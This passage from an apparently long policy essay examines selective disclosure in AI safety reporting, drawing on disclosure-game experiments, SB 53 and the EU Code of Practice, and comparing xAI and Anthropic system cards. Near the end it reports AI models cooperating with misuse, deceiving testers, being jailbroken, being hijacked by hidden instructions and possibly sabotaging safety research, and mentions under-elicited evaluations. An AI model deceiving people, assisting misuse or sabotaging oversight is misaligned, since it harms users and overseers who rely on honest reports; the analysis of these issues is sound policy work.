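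Senders made mistakes too. When receivers guess about 2.25, senders gain by hiding a 2 but not by hiding a 3, yet they hid more than a quarter of their 3s. Farina and Leccese also cite a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which some senders stayed silent even though the receiver was a computer and so could not be naive. Naive receivers therefore explain only part of why people withhold information.

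Feedback greatly increases disclosure. In Farina and Leccese's account of the original experiment, disclosure rose over successive rounds when Jin and colleagues told players the result of each one. It became almost complete when players also switched at random between the two roles.

### When readers see only some of the evidence

A system card usually reports some tests and leaves out others, which is closer to the two-number game. In that game, senders revealed exactly one of their numbers in 37 per cent of rounds, and in 78 per cent of those rounds the number they hid was the lower one.

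Seeing a gap next to a disclosed number did not make receivers more sceptical. Their average guess went up to 2.58, an error as large as if 63 per cent of them had guessed 3. The senders had expected such a gap to look suspicious. They predicted an average guess of 1.75 when one number was missing and 1.97 when both were. They also revealed 33 per cent of their 1s and 2s, twice the share in the one-number game.

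So senders disclosed more because they feared a reaction that never came. The players had no way to find this out, but a company can watch its sales and press coverage after it omits a result. If nobody objects, it may omit more the next time.

A developer usually has far more than two results to choose from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues studied this situation with 414 students at Columbia and New York University in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026). In their experiment, a sender sees whether an urn is red or yellow and draws some balls from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. In a red urn 45 per cent of the balls are As, compared with 10 per cent in a yellow urn. The sender may show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, and earns more if the receiver thinks the urn is probably red. Both players know how many balls the sender drew.

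When senders drew as many balls as they could show, they withheld about a third of them. When they drew ten or fifty, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, because they could pick good ones. With an A scored as 4 and a D or a withheld ball scored as 1, the senders' average score rose from 2.31 when they drew one ball to 3.63 when they chose one from ten.

An A that the sender has picked out may tell the receiver very little about the urn's colour, because someone who draws fifty balls from a yellow urn will get at least one A 99.5 per cent of the time. If both players behave as the theory predicts, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess is 0.48 when the sender draws and shows one ball, but 0.05 when the sender shows the best of fifty. A moderate amount of selection can help the receiver, though. The predicted correlation is 0.70 when the sender draws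 three balls and shows them all, and 0.85 when the sender shows the best three of ten, because a yellow urn seldom produces three As in ten draws.

Receivers trusted the same set of balls less when the sender had drawn more balls, but they were still too optimistic in every version of the game. Their errors were about as large for hand-picked balls as for missing ones. Hand-picking did more damage overall because it was much more common.

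Farina and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring senders to show a fixed number of items achieves little when they have many to choose from, because they already show that many. Such a rule can even do harm. A minority of senders, whom the paper calls deception averse, held back their As when the urn was yellow so as not to mislead anyone. Their silence was informative, and a rule that made them show every ball would have removed that information. An AI developer might likewise leave out an excellent benchmark score because it suspects the questions were in the model's training data.

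### Salad dressing, films and restaurants

Laboratory games leave out most of what surrounds a real purchase, so evidence from markets is also useful. Nutrition labels were voluntary on most American food until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) compared salad dressings before and after the change, using label information and supermarket scanner data. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most higher-fat ones did not.

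Unraveling seems to have stopped partway in the salad dressing market that Mathios studied. Although labelling was cheap and credible, the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and sales of the fattiest fell significantly once they had to carry a label. Mathios takes this as evidence that compulsory labels can matter even where voluntary ones work fairly well. The drop in sales is weaker evidence that shoppers were naive. Even sceptical shoppers can judge an unlabelled dressing only by the average of the unlabelled group, so the worst products in that group would lose sales once labelled, whatever shoppers had assumed. It is harder to explain why producers of the leaner unlabelled dressings did not label them. Shoppers may have been too trusting of unlabelled products, or they may not have cared much about fat.

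Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which the trade calls a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo note that these films tend to be below average, so an alert filmgoer should take the lack of reviews as a warning. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), they examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings were associated with 10 to 30 per cent more domestic box-office revenue and a pattern of disappointment among fans. They accept that the studios' choice of which films to withhold may explain part of the difference.

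An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, put the gain from opening a film cold at 15 per cent in domestic cinemas but found none in foreign markets or DVD sales. The absence of a gain on DVD is what one would expect if the advantage came from uninformed audiences, because anyone can read the reviews by then. The draft estimates that filmgoers think one or two steps ahead, which is too few for complete unraveling. Yet studios opened only 7 per cent of films cold. Like the senders in the two-number game, they seem to have overestimated how suspicious their audience would be.

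The silent sellers discussed so far mostly had something to hide, but in some markets the best sellers are silent too. In *Strategic disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2015) looked at which rankings 240 MBA programmes displayed on their websites. The top schools were the least likely to display their rankings, and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Schools that did badly in the *U.S. News* rankings were more likely to advertise a Princeton Review certification instead.

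Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, behaved similarly after the county introduced voluntary hygiene grades from A to D in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse inspections generally posted less often, as unraveling predicts. Among the A restaurants, however, the cleanest posted less often than those with weaker As.

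Bederson and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to countersignalling, in which strong performers withhold proof of their quality because offering it would make them look like middling performers who need to prove themselves. A reader who always assumes the worst about silence will then sometimes be badly wrong. Silence from strong performers also makes it harder to identify sellers who are hiding poor results.

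Los Angeles made restaurant grade cards compulsory in 1998, and Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospitalisations for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 per cent as a result. Advocates of disclosure have relied heavily on that figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the data and found the result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading.

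Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison matters more because those counties had the same outbreak. The health benefit is therefore unproven, but it could still be real, because Ho and colleagues found that better designs lacked the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect.

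Firmer evidence shows that diners respond to hygiene information when it is put in front of them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a project with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, although it used the same low-score threshold. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one. If people can overlook a bad score until it comes with a warning, they are even more likely to overlook a missing score.

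### Readers who do discount silence

The best evidence that readers are sceptical of silence comes from people with experience of disclosure games. Farina and Leccese cite experiments by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in 1989 and by King and Wallin in 1991 in which players withheld too much at first but tended to stop as they learned. They also cite a study outside the laboratory by Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), which found that disclosure in the American streetcar industry of the 1890s increased with learning.

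Competition can also increase disclosure, even when readers are no more sceptical than before. In a 2021 experiment by Sheth, which Farina and Leccese discuss, receivers could see two rival senders and choose which one to deal with more often. Senders hid much less than they did without a rival. They expected receivers to favour whoever disclosed, though they did not think receivers had become more suspicious of silence. AI customers can switch developers in the same way if they can tell that one has published something its rival has left out.

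None of these experiments used professional safety evaluators or regulators. They show that people learn to distrust silence when they repeatedly find out what was withheld, but an expert who never finds out may not learn to distrust it.

### What carries over to AI

Readers of AI safety documents find out about some omissions and not others. If a system card leaves out how easily users can talk a model into ignoring its rules, people will find out within days of release, and they may read that developer's next card with more suspicion. If the card leaves out a worrying internal experiment, readers may never learn about it. They are then in the same position as the Maryland students, who played 50 rounds without feedback.

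Unlike ordinary customers, specialists know what tests exist and can notice when one is missing. How much this helps depends on how much the developer cares about their opinion. Suppose trusting readers account for 80 per cent of what a developer stands to gain from a better reputation. On the uniform scale, where developers' results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those with results below 0.44 would then stay silent even if every specialist took their silence as a sign of poor results. A few specialists can change this if journalists or large customers listen to them, and so can a regulator with the power to delay a release.

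Favourable public information can make silence look harmless. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's secret information. The more favourable the signal was, the less senders disclosed, and the higher receivers guessed when the sender disclosed nothing. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, because it was good enough to change receivers' minds but too noisy to replace what the sender withheld. A strong safety reputation or a high place on an outside ranking probably has a similar effect for an AI developer.

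Customers may also prefer not to draw the sceptical conclusion. *Motivated Skepticism*, by Hagenbach and Saucet, reports experiments in which some receivers read about a neutral fact and others about something that affected their self-image. Compared with the neutral case, receivers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism would have led them to an unwelcome belief about themselves, and no more sceptical when it would have led to a flattering one. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around a model has a different kind of stake, but it too has reason not to dwell on a gap in the system card.

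The laboratory tasks were also easier than reading a system card. Receivers knew that the secret number lay between 1 and 5 and that the sender wanted them to guess high. Shoppers who worried about fat knew that less was better. Readers of a system card often have no agreed ranking of results, so even a suspicious customer who notices a missing test may not know what to suspect.

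## What a legal minimum does to disclosure above it and to testing

A legal minimum gives readers some information about every developer, including those that volunteer nothing. Once readers know that a developer has met a basic standard, they have less reason to suspect the worst when it discloses nothing more, and the developer has less reason to pay to prove them wrong.

### A free pass-or-fail label

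In the uniform-scale example, readers are sceptical and publishing an exact result costs c. Without a law, developers with results below 2c stay silent. Suppose a law gives every developer a free, credible label showing whether its result reaches 0.3. A developer can still publish its exact result at cost c.

Let c be 0.1. Without the label, the bottom 20 per cent of developers stay silent, and readers give them an estimate of 0.1. With the label, readers judge the developers that failed separately from those that passed. Nothing changes for those that failed: developers below 0.2 stay silent and those between 0.2 and 0.3 publish. Among those that passed, the developers between 0.3 and some cutoff y stay silent, and readers estimate their average at (0.3 + y)/2. The developer at the cutoff gains nothing by publishing, so

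y − 0.1 = (0.3 + y)/2, which gives y = 0.5.

Developers between 0.3 and 0.5 used to publish and now stay silent. A developer at 0.35, for example, netted 0.25 by publishing, but with the label it receives an estimate of 0.4 if it stays silent. The share of developers that stay silent doubles from 20 to 40 per cent.

Readers end up knowing less. One way to measure their remaining uncertainty is the average squared gap between a developer's true result and the readers' estimate, which is zero when the result is published. A silent band of width s adds s³/12 to this average, so one band of width 0.2 adds 0.00067 and two add 0.00133.

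| Cost of publishing (c) | Silent without label | Silent with label | Remaining variance without label | Remaining variance with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 0.00067 | 0.00133 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 70% | 0.0053 | 0.0076 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 90% | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 100% | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.083 | 0.031 |

At c = 0.4, only the top fifth of developers would publish without a law. With the label, even these developers don't publish, but readers are better informed overall because they can now tell the bottom 30 per cent from the rest. The label starts to help at a cost of about 0.36, so a coarse minimum leaves readers worse informed where the cost of disclosure is low and better informed where few developers would have disclosed voluntarily.

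These numbers are only an illustration, and no AI law provides for such a label. The closest equivalent is a developer's statement, in a required report, that its model stayed below a danger threshold in the developer's own framework. Such a statement is neither free nor fully credible. The calculation also leaves out the money the label saves developers, whose average spending on publishing falls from 0.08 to 0.06 at c = 0.1.

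When the cost of disclosure is low, the label's harm also depends on every reader being sceptical, which the experiments on silence give good reason to doubt. Suppose a quarter of readers are trusting and assume that a silent developer is average for its group. With c = 0.1 and no label, developers below 0.36 stay silent, and the trusting readers badly overrate them. With the label, 52 per cent of developers stay silent, but trusting readers no longer mistake the worst developers for average ones. The average squared error across all readers falls from 0.013 to 0.006, whereas the label doubles the error when every reader is sceptical.

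Adding a few more bands to the label would not necessarily help. With sceptical readers and c = 0.1, a compulsory label with five equal bands would end voluntary publication, because no developer could gain enough within its band to cover the cost. The remaining variance would be 0.0033, five times what it was without a label. The label would need at least twelve bands to leave readers better informed than they would be with no law.

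### Coarse grades

Coarse grades can be useful when companies can't be forced to take part. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2018) studies a certifier that wants to inform the public as much as possible but has to persuade firms to apply. If the certifier reports exact scores and applying costs a firm c, firms that would score below 2c don't apply. The certifier can attract those between c and 2c by giving them only a "pass", while reporting exact scores above 2c. With c = 0.1, a firm at 0.12 would not pay to have its exact score announced. It will pay for a pass, because readers value a firm with a pass at 0.15 and one that stays away at 0.05, a difference that covers the cost of applying. Readers' remaining uncertainty, measured as variance, falls to a quarter of what it was under exact grading.

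This reason for vagueness disappears once a law can compel everyone to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labeling schemes in OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory schemes did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the energy use and expected cost.

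The voluntary safety commitments that AI companies signed before the state laws may have had to be vague to attract signatures. A statute applies whether or not companies agree to it, though the amendments to SB 53 show that legislators also bargain with the companies they regulate. If legislators settle for a coarse requirement, every covered company has to comply, but some may withhold exact results that they would otherwise have published.

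### When rules crowd disclosure out

The label discourages voluntary disclosure because it covers the same subject as the exact result. In *Financial Reporting and Supplemental Voluntary Disclosures*, Bagnoli and Watts (2007) describe the standard result that required disclosure substitutes for voluntary disclosure when a manager's private information is just another indication of what the company is worth. The more readers already know, the less publishing changes their estimate, but the cost of publishing stays the same.

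A duty to disclose only bad news can crowd out even more voluntary disclosure. *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement* (Xue, 2019) analyses such rules in chapters based on joint work with Jeremy Bertomeu and Igor Vaysman. The model assumes that results cluster around a typical value. In a simple version, results range from 0 to 1, becoming steadily more common up to 0.5 and steadily rarer after it, and any disclosure, required or voluntary, has a cost of 0.1. Without a law, developers with results below 0.3 stay silent, and they make up 18 per cent of the total. If the law requires every developer below 0.4 to disclose, readers can infer that a silent developer's result is at least 0.4. Developers between 0.4 and 0.6 then stay silent, because readers estimate their results at 0.5 on average and even the best of them would net no more than that by publishing. They make up 36 per cent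 of developers, so the law reduces the share that disclose from 82 to 64 per cent.

Xue counts this as an improvement. When a company publishes good news, the companies that remain silent look worse, and some of them spend money on disclosure to distinguish themselves. Requiring the worst companies to disclose makes silence look less bad, which saves the companies in the middle that expense. The argument requires disclosure costs to be a loss to society. Xue notes that if another party gained everything the disclosing company lost, the best rule would be full disclosure. Some of an AI developer's costs are gains to others, since a rival benefits from a leaked training method and an injured plaintiff from a damages award. Outsiders also benefit from safety results, so disclosure that is excessive in Xue's basic model may be worth having.

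Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news crowds out good news, because investors find a company's silence reassuring when hiding a problem would be expensive. They still conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive. Crowding out therefore doesn't always mean that a rule has failed. If silence reliably means that nothing is wrong, readers don't need a statement saying so, but they do need to know that bad news would have reached them. California's confidential incident reports can't give the public this reassurance, because people don't see whether a particular developer has filed one.

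Companies also make up for some of the reduction in mandatory disclosure by disclosing more voluntarily. Yu (2011), in *The Interaction of Voluntary and Mandatory Disclosures*, studied companies' disclosure after the US securities regulator stopped requiring those that used international accounting standards to reconcile their figures with American ones. The findings were broadly consistent with companies adjusting their voluntary disclosure to reach the total amount they preferred. *Disclosure Substitution*, a study of companies that redact required filings, predicts that managers who withhold details will be more likely to volunteer a broader figure, such as an earnings forecast, and reports evidence consistent with this. An AI developer might likewise remove the details of its cyberattack tests and add a general statement about cyber safety, which would give readers less to check even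 though the developer published about as many statements as before.

### When rules draw disclosure out

A required report can also give companies a reason to say more. Bagnoli and Watts model a manager whose private information helps readers interpret the required figures. Whether she speaks, and what she says, depends on whether the required report contains good or bad news.

Suppose a law makes a developer publish that its model scored 60 per cent on a difficult virology test. The figure sounds alarming on its own, so if the developer knows that novices with a search engine scored 55 per cent, it has a strong reason to publish that too. Few people would have wanted to see the comparison without the required score. If the model had scored 10 per cent, the developer would have had little to explain. Bagnoli and Watts (2006), in a working version of their paper, predict that companies with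 more surprising reports volunteer more information. But companies still choose what to add, and if the novices had scored 20 per cent, the developer would probably have left the comparison out.

Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, showed more generally that what a company must report shapes its whole strategy for voluntary disclosure. Xue notes that, on Einhorn's analysis, a required report can change whether a given piece of information counts as good or bad news. Suppose a developer must report how often its new model deceived testers, and its previous model did so in 20 per cent of trials. Publishing the earlier figure makes the new model look like an improvement if its rate is 10 per cent, but a deterioration if it is 30 per cent. The same rule can therefore lead one company to publish its earlier result and another to withhold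 it.

Required reports can also make voluntary statements easier to believe. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements* (2010) describes a test of this "confirmation hypothesis". A manager who knows auditors will later check the company's results has reason to forecast honestly and precisely, so investors can put more trust in information they cannot check directly. An AI developer's forecast that its next model will stay below a danger threshold would likewise be more credible if an independent body later checked the result. The Illinois audits come closest to this, but they cover safety practices in general.

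Whether companies disclose good news also depends on how hard the standard is to meet. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) considers readers who have some information of their own about the company. Among companies with good news, the weakest gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can make a company look weak. Companies may therefore withhold good news if the standard is easy or readers already expect them to do well. If the standard is hard enough or has fine enough grades, the only equilibrium is for every company with good news to disclose it. A developer with a strong safety reputation gains little by announcing that it passed an easy test, and may look as if it needed to. This resembles the countersignalling among the cleanest Arizona restaurants, and it suggests that an easy minimum is unlikely to encourage much voluntary disclosure.

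The effect on voluntary disclosure therefore depends largely on whether the required information answers readers' question or raises a new one. Readers told only that a model passed tend to have their answer. If they see a specific score, they may also want to know how hard the test was and how people or earlier models performed. But Bagnoli and Watts found that changes to a rule can reduce voluntary disclosure even when the extra information would have helped readers understand the required report.

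Comparing companies is a poor way to tell which effect is stronger. In Xue's model, more precise information or a lower cost of disclosure leads both to wider disclosure rules and to more voluntary disclosure. A survey might therefore find that the most heavily regulated companies volunteer the most, even if regulation reduced what each of them volunteered.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

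So far we have assumed that every developer has a result to publish or withhold. In practice, developers choose which tests to run, and a duty to disclose the results makes running a test less attractive. A developer that hasn't run a test can truthfully say it doesn't know how its model would do.

Suppose a test costs 0.05, publishing is free, and one developer in ten cannot run the test. If disclosure is voluntary, Dye's model applies, and developers hide results below 0.24, which is also the readers' estimate for a silent developer. A developer that runs the test can publish a result above that level and hide one below it, so it expects an estimate of 0.53, or 0.48 after subtracting the cost of the test. Because it would get only 0.24 without testing, every developer that can run the test does so, and 68 per cent of all developers publish a result.

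Now suppose the law requires every developer with a result to publish it, and regulators can find out who has one. A developer that tests expects an estimate of 0.5 on average, minus the test's cost of 0.05. A developer that does not test gets the full 0.5, because readers know it is not hiding a result and treat it as average. No developer therefore runs the test, and the remaining variance rises from 0.019 to its maximum of 0.083. Cutting the test's cost to a hundredth would not change this, since the developer would still gain nothing on average by testing.

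Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analysed this trade-off in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, for a market in which customers value a product differently and companies set their own prices. A duty to disclose reduces testing but does not end it, because a company that knows its product's risk can still choose a better price. A test is always more valuable under voluntary disclosure, because a company can hide a bad result and because a company that has not tested suffers when customers suspect it of hiding one.

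Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose reveals all the bad news companies have, while voluntary disclosure leads more companies to test and so reveals more good news. They found no simple condition for telling which effect is larger. They cite earlier work, including a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite on the case where information costs nothing to acquire.

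Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to compulsory disclosure by sellers. Its main conclusion was that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate. The example of the 0.05 test shows why this might happen. Developers as a group spend money on testing, but readers' estimates still average 0.5, so one developer's gain is another's loss. Shavell distinguishes information that only tells someone in advance what a thing is worth from information that can raise its value. A test that only moved customers from one developer to another would provide something close to the first kind. But a developer that learns its model can help build a weapon can retrain the model or restrict access to it, so discouraging that test is much more serious.

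Developers also tend to have suspicions about a model before they formally test it, and this affects who avoids testing. Suppose half of them have good reason to expect a result above 0.5 and the other half expect one below. Under a duty to disclose, the optimistic half run the test because it raises readers' average estimate of their models to 0.75. The pessimistic half don't, because readers already put their models at 0.25 and a test would, on average, only confirm this. Readers are right to be suspicious of the untested models, but these are the ones that most need testing, and nobody learns which of them are dangerous. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure gives the best possible outcome when buyers and sellers start with the same information, but not when sellers know more even before they investigate.

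Liability can change these incentives. Polinsky and Shavell found that if a company must compensate customers for all harm, even when it wasn't careless, customers no longer care how risky the product is, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If the company pays only when it was careless, the problem remains. Their model covers harm to paying customers, while AI disclosure laws mainly address disasters that would kill people who never bought anything from the developer.

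### Laws that ask for whatever tests were run

California's SB 53 gives large developers some incentive to promise fewer or vaguer tests. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the public duty to report risk assessments covers those that a large developer conducted under its own framework. A developer that skips a promised test risks a penalty, but it chooses which tests to promise. It can leave out a test that might produce an embarrassing result, or describe the test so loosely that a weak version would satisfy the description.

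Limiting the public duty to framework assessments protects some testing, because researchers can try an unusual experiment without committing the company to publish the result in its transparency report. But the company can also keep that result from the public, as with the tenth biological weapons test in the earlier hypothetical case. If the law required publication of every experiment, companies would never run some of the worrying ones. The separate duty to summarise internal-use assessments is broader, but it should deter less testing because those summaries go to the state in confidence.

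Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it less thoroughly, if it has to report only when it carries one out and the law sets no minimum for the assessment. They also cite an argument by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that reporting on a regular schedule avoids the pressure to rush assessments just before a release.

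A duty to disclose also deters testing only if developers expect to be caught hiding a result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out what a company knows. Otherwise a developer could run a test, dislike the result and claim it never ran the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. To the extent that this is right, the law discourages testing less than the theory predicts, but only because developers can get away with hiding the results.

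### Requiring the tests themselves

The remedy is to require developers to run a minimum set of assessments and disclose the results. A developer then can't gain by remaining ignorant and can't claim to have no result. If the law required every developer that can run the 0.05 test to run it and publish the result, readers would know the results of nine developers in ten and could safely treat the tenth as average.

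Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must complete a full assessment of systemic risk at least before it puts a model on the market. It has to identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the model again. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In the frameworks they wrote for themselves, companies had promised to assess less than this. AI Frontiers found that none of these frameworks covered all four risks comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.

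A developer might still run a required test badly, for example by giving the model too little time or no useful tools, so that a dangerous model scores low. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely misusers could do with the model. Examples include adding tools, fine-tuning the model and giving it more computing time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

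The choice of test also affects how much readers can learn from a result. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who do not yet know the quality of what they are selling and can choose how to test it. When sellers make this choice, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate. They found that an authority acting for society could raise the standard to give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests. This supports having someone other than the developer set the threshold that a model must stay below.

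Regulators can require only the tests they know to ask for, and existing product rules are often narrow. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. AI models change much faster than bicycles, so a fixed list of tests would soon have gaps. The Code partly addresses this by requiring lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, with a deeper assessment if the results show a need for one.

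Developers still have an incentive not to run tests that aren't on the list. A developer that investigates a new danger may find something it has to disclose, while a rival that never looks has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that governments get the information and companies aren't punished for finding problems.

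## What model cards and transparency reports say beyond the minimum

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. Under section 22757.12(c), every developer must give seven facts: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also provide four summaries, covering the risk assessments they made under their own frameworks, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the frameworks. The law encourages further disclosure but does not require it.

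A smaller developer could cover the seven facts in two sentences. It could say that the model came out on 4 May, works in English and Spanish, produces text and suits office work, and that customers may not use it for anything illegal, then give a web address and an email address. A large developer might need only four more sentences, saying that it tested the model for the risks in its framework, that the model stayed below every threshold, that one outside firm helped with the biological tests, and that a safety committee approved the release. Readers would learn little more from those four sentences than from a pass-or-fail label. The law sets no minimum length for a summary, although the Attorney General could argue that a single sentence doesn't count as one.

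### A thin card and a long one

No large developer seems to publish anything quite that short. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is one of the shorter examples, at eight pages including references. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, published four months later, is five times as long. xAI had updated its safety framework just before the law took effect, and it says there that the framework complies with SB 53 (xAI, 2025).

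| Required item | Grok 4.20 card (April, 8 pages) | Grok 4.6 card (August, 40 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Given | Given |
| Contact | A media email address | Apparently none |
| Release date | Only the card's own date | Only the card's own date |
| Languages | Five named, plus "several dozen others" | Apparently no list |
| Output | Text | Text |
| Intended uses | General assistant for everyday and professional tasks | Chiefly coding, engineering and office work |
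| Restrictions | Acceptable use policy; human oversight for high-risk uses | Much the same |
| Risk assessments | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, jailbreaks, honesty |
| Results | Scores, mostly beside those of Grok 4 | Scores, mostly beside those of Grok 4.5 |
| Outside evaluators | Unnamed, with no findings reported | Unnamed for cyberattacks, but said to agree with xAI's results |
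| Other steps | Refusal training and input filters | Refusal training and several kinds of filter |

The eight-page card follows the statute's list closely, but it also includes unfavourable results that xAI could probably have left out. In a test of whether AI agents will commit fraud, cybercrime and harassment, Grok 4.20 failed to refuse 30 per cent of the time. Most of those tasks fall well short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. When its instructions encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32 per cent of scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4.

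Publishing the figures also lets readers check a developer's claims about them. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than the human baseline on a test about cloning genes, but in its own results the model scored 67 per cent and the humans 60. The claim would have been true of Grok 4, which scored 45. Without the numbers, readers would have had only the mistaken, more reassuring claim.

The missing release date matters because SB 53 requires the report at or before release. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* quotes Musk promoting Grok 4.20's answers on 17 February, seven weeks before the date on the card. xAI may have published an earlier version of the card, or it may have regarded the February model as a test, since the law doesn't count it as deployment when a developer gives outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Readers can't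 tell which from the card.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has 319 pages, about 40 times as many as the Grok 4.20 card. SB 53 would require only a small part of this. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports in a few sentences on evaluations under the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the summary, Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and it showed no new worrying alignment properties. Such a summary, plus a line on outside evaluators and the seven basic facts, might be enough to comply.

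The June card goes well beyond this. It includes tests unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic also corrects the card in public. Two days after publication, it added a credit for the Center for AI Safety's contribution to a virology test and changed a statement about which setting had worked best on Vending-Bench. xAI doesn't name the outsiders who audited Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming or report what they found. SB 53 doesn't require either, only a statement of the extent of their involvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again has more than 200 pages.

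Length is a poor measure of candour, however, as the Grok 4.6 card shows. xAI says the card is mainly meant to describe the model's capabilities, which take up 21 pages, compared with 11 for safety. The company names 14 evaluation partners but doesn't identify the ones who tested an unrestricted version of the model for cyberattack skills. The card does include some unwelcome results. For one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the success rate rose from 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.5 to 3.9 per cent for Grok 4.6.

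The longer Grok 4.6 card has no section for several tests in the Grok 4.20 card, including the sabotage audit, the manipulation test and the test of whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack the model. A reader can't tell whether xAI stopped running these tests or stopped publishing the results. In Dye's model, this uncertainty lets developers hide bad results. xAI also changed its honesty test so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. That may well be an improvement, but Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate of 1.9 per cent can't be compared with Grok 4.20's 27 per cent as a result.

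### From missing cards to a disputed release

A year earlier, critics complained that xAI had published nothing. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had released Grok 4 without a system card, while other leading labs had been criticized for publishing theirs late. xAI later produced a card for Grok 4, and it now issues one with its main models. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the watchdog AI Lab Watch's claim that xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in violation of the safety policy it published in August.

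Breaking such a policy can lead to a penalty under SB 53, and a public allegation came within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, another watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. This coding model was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

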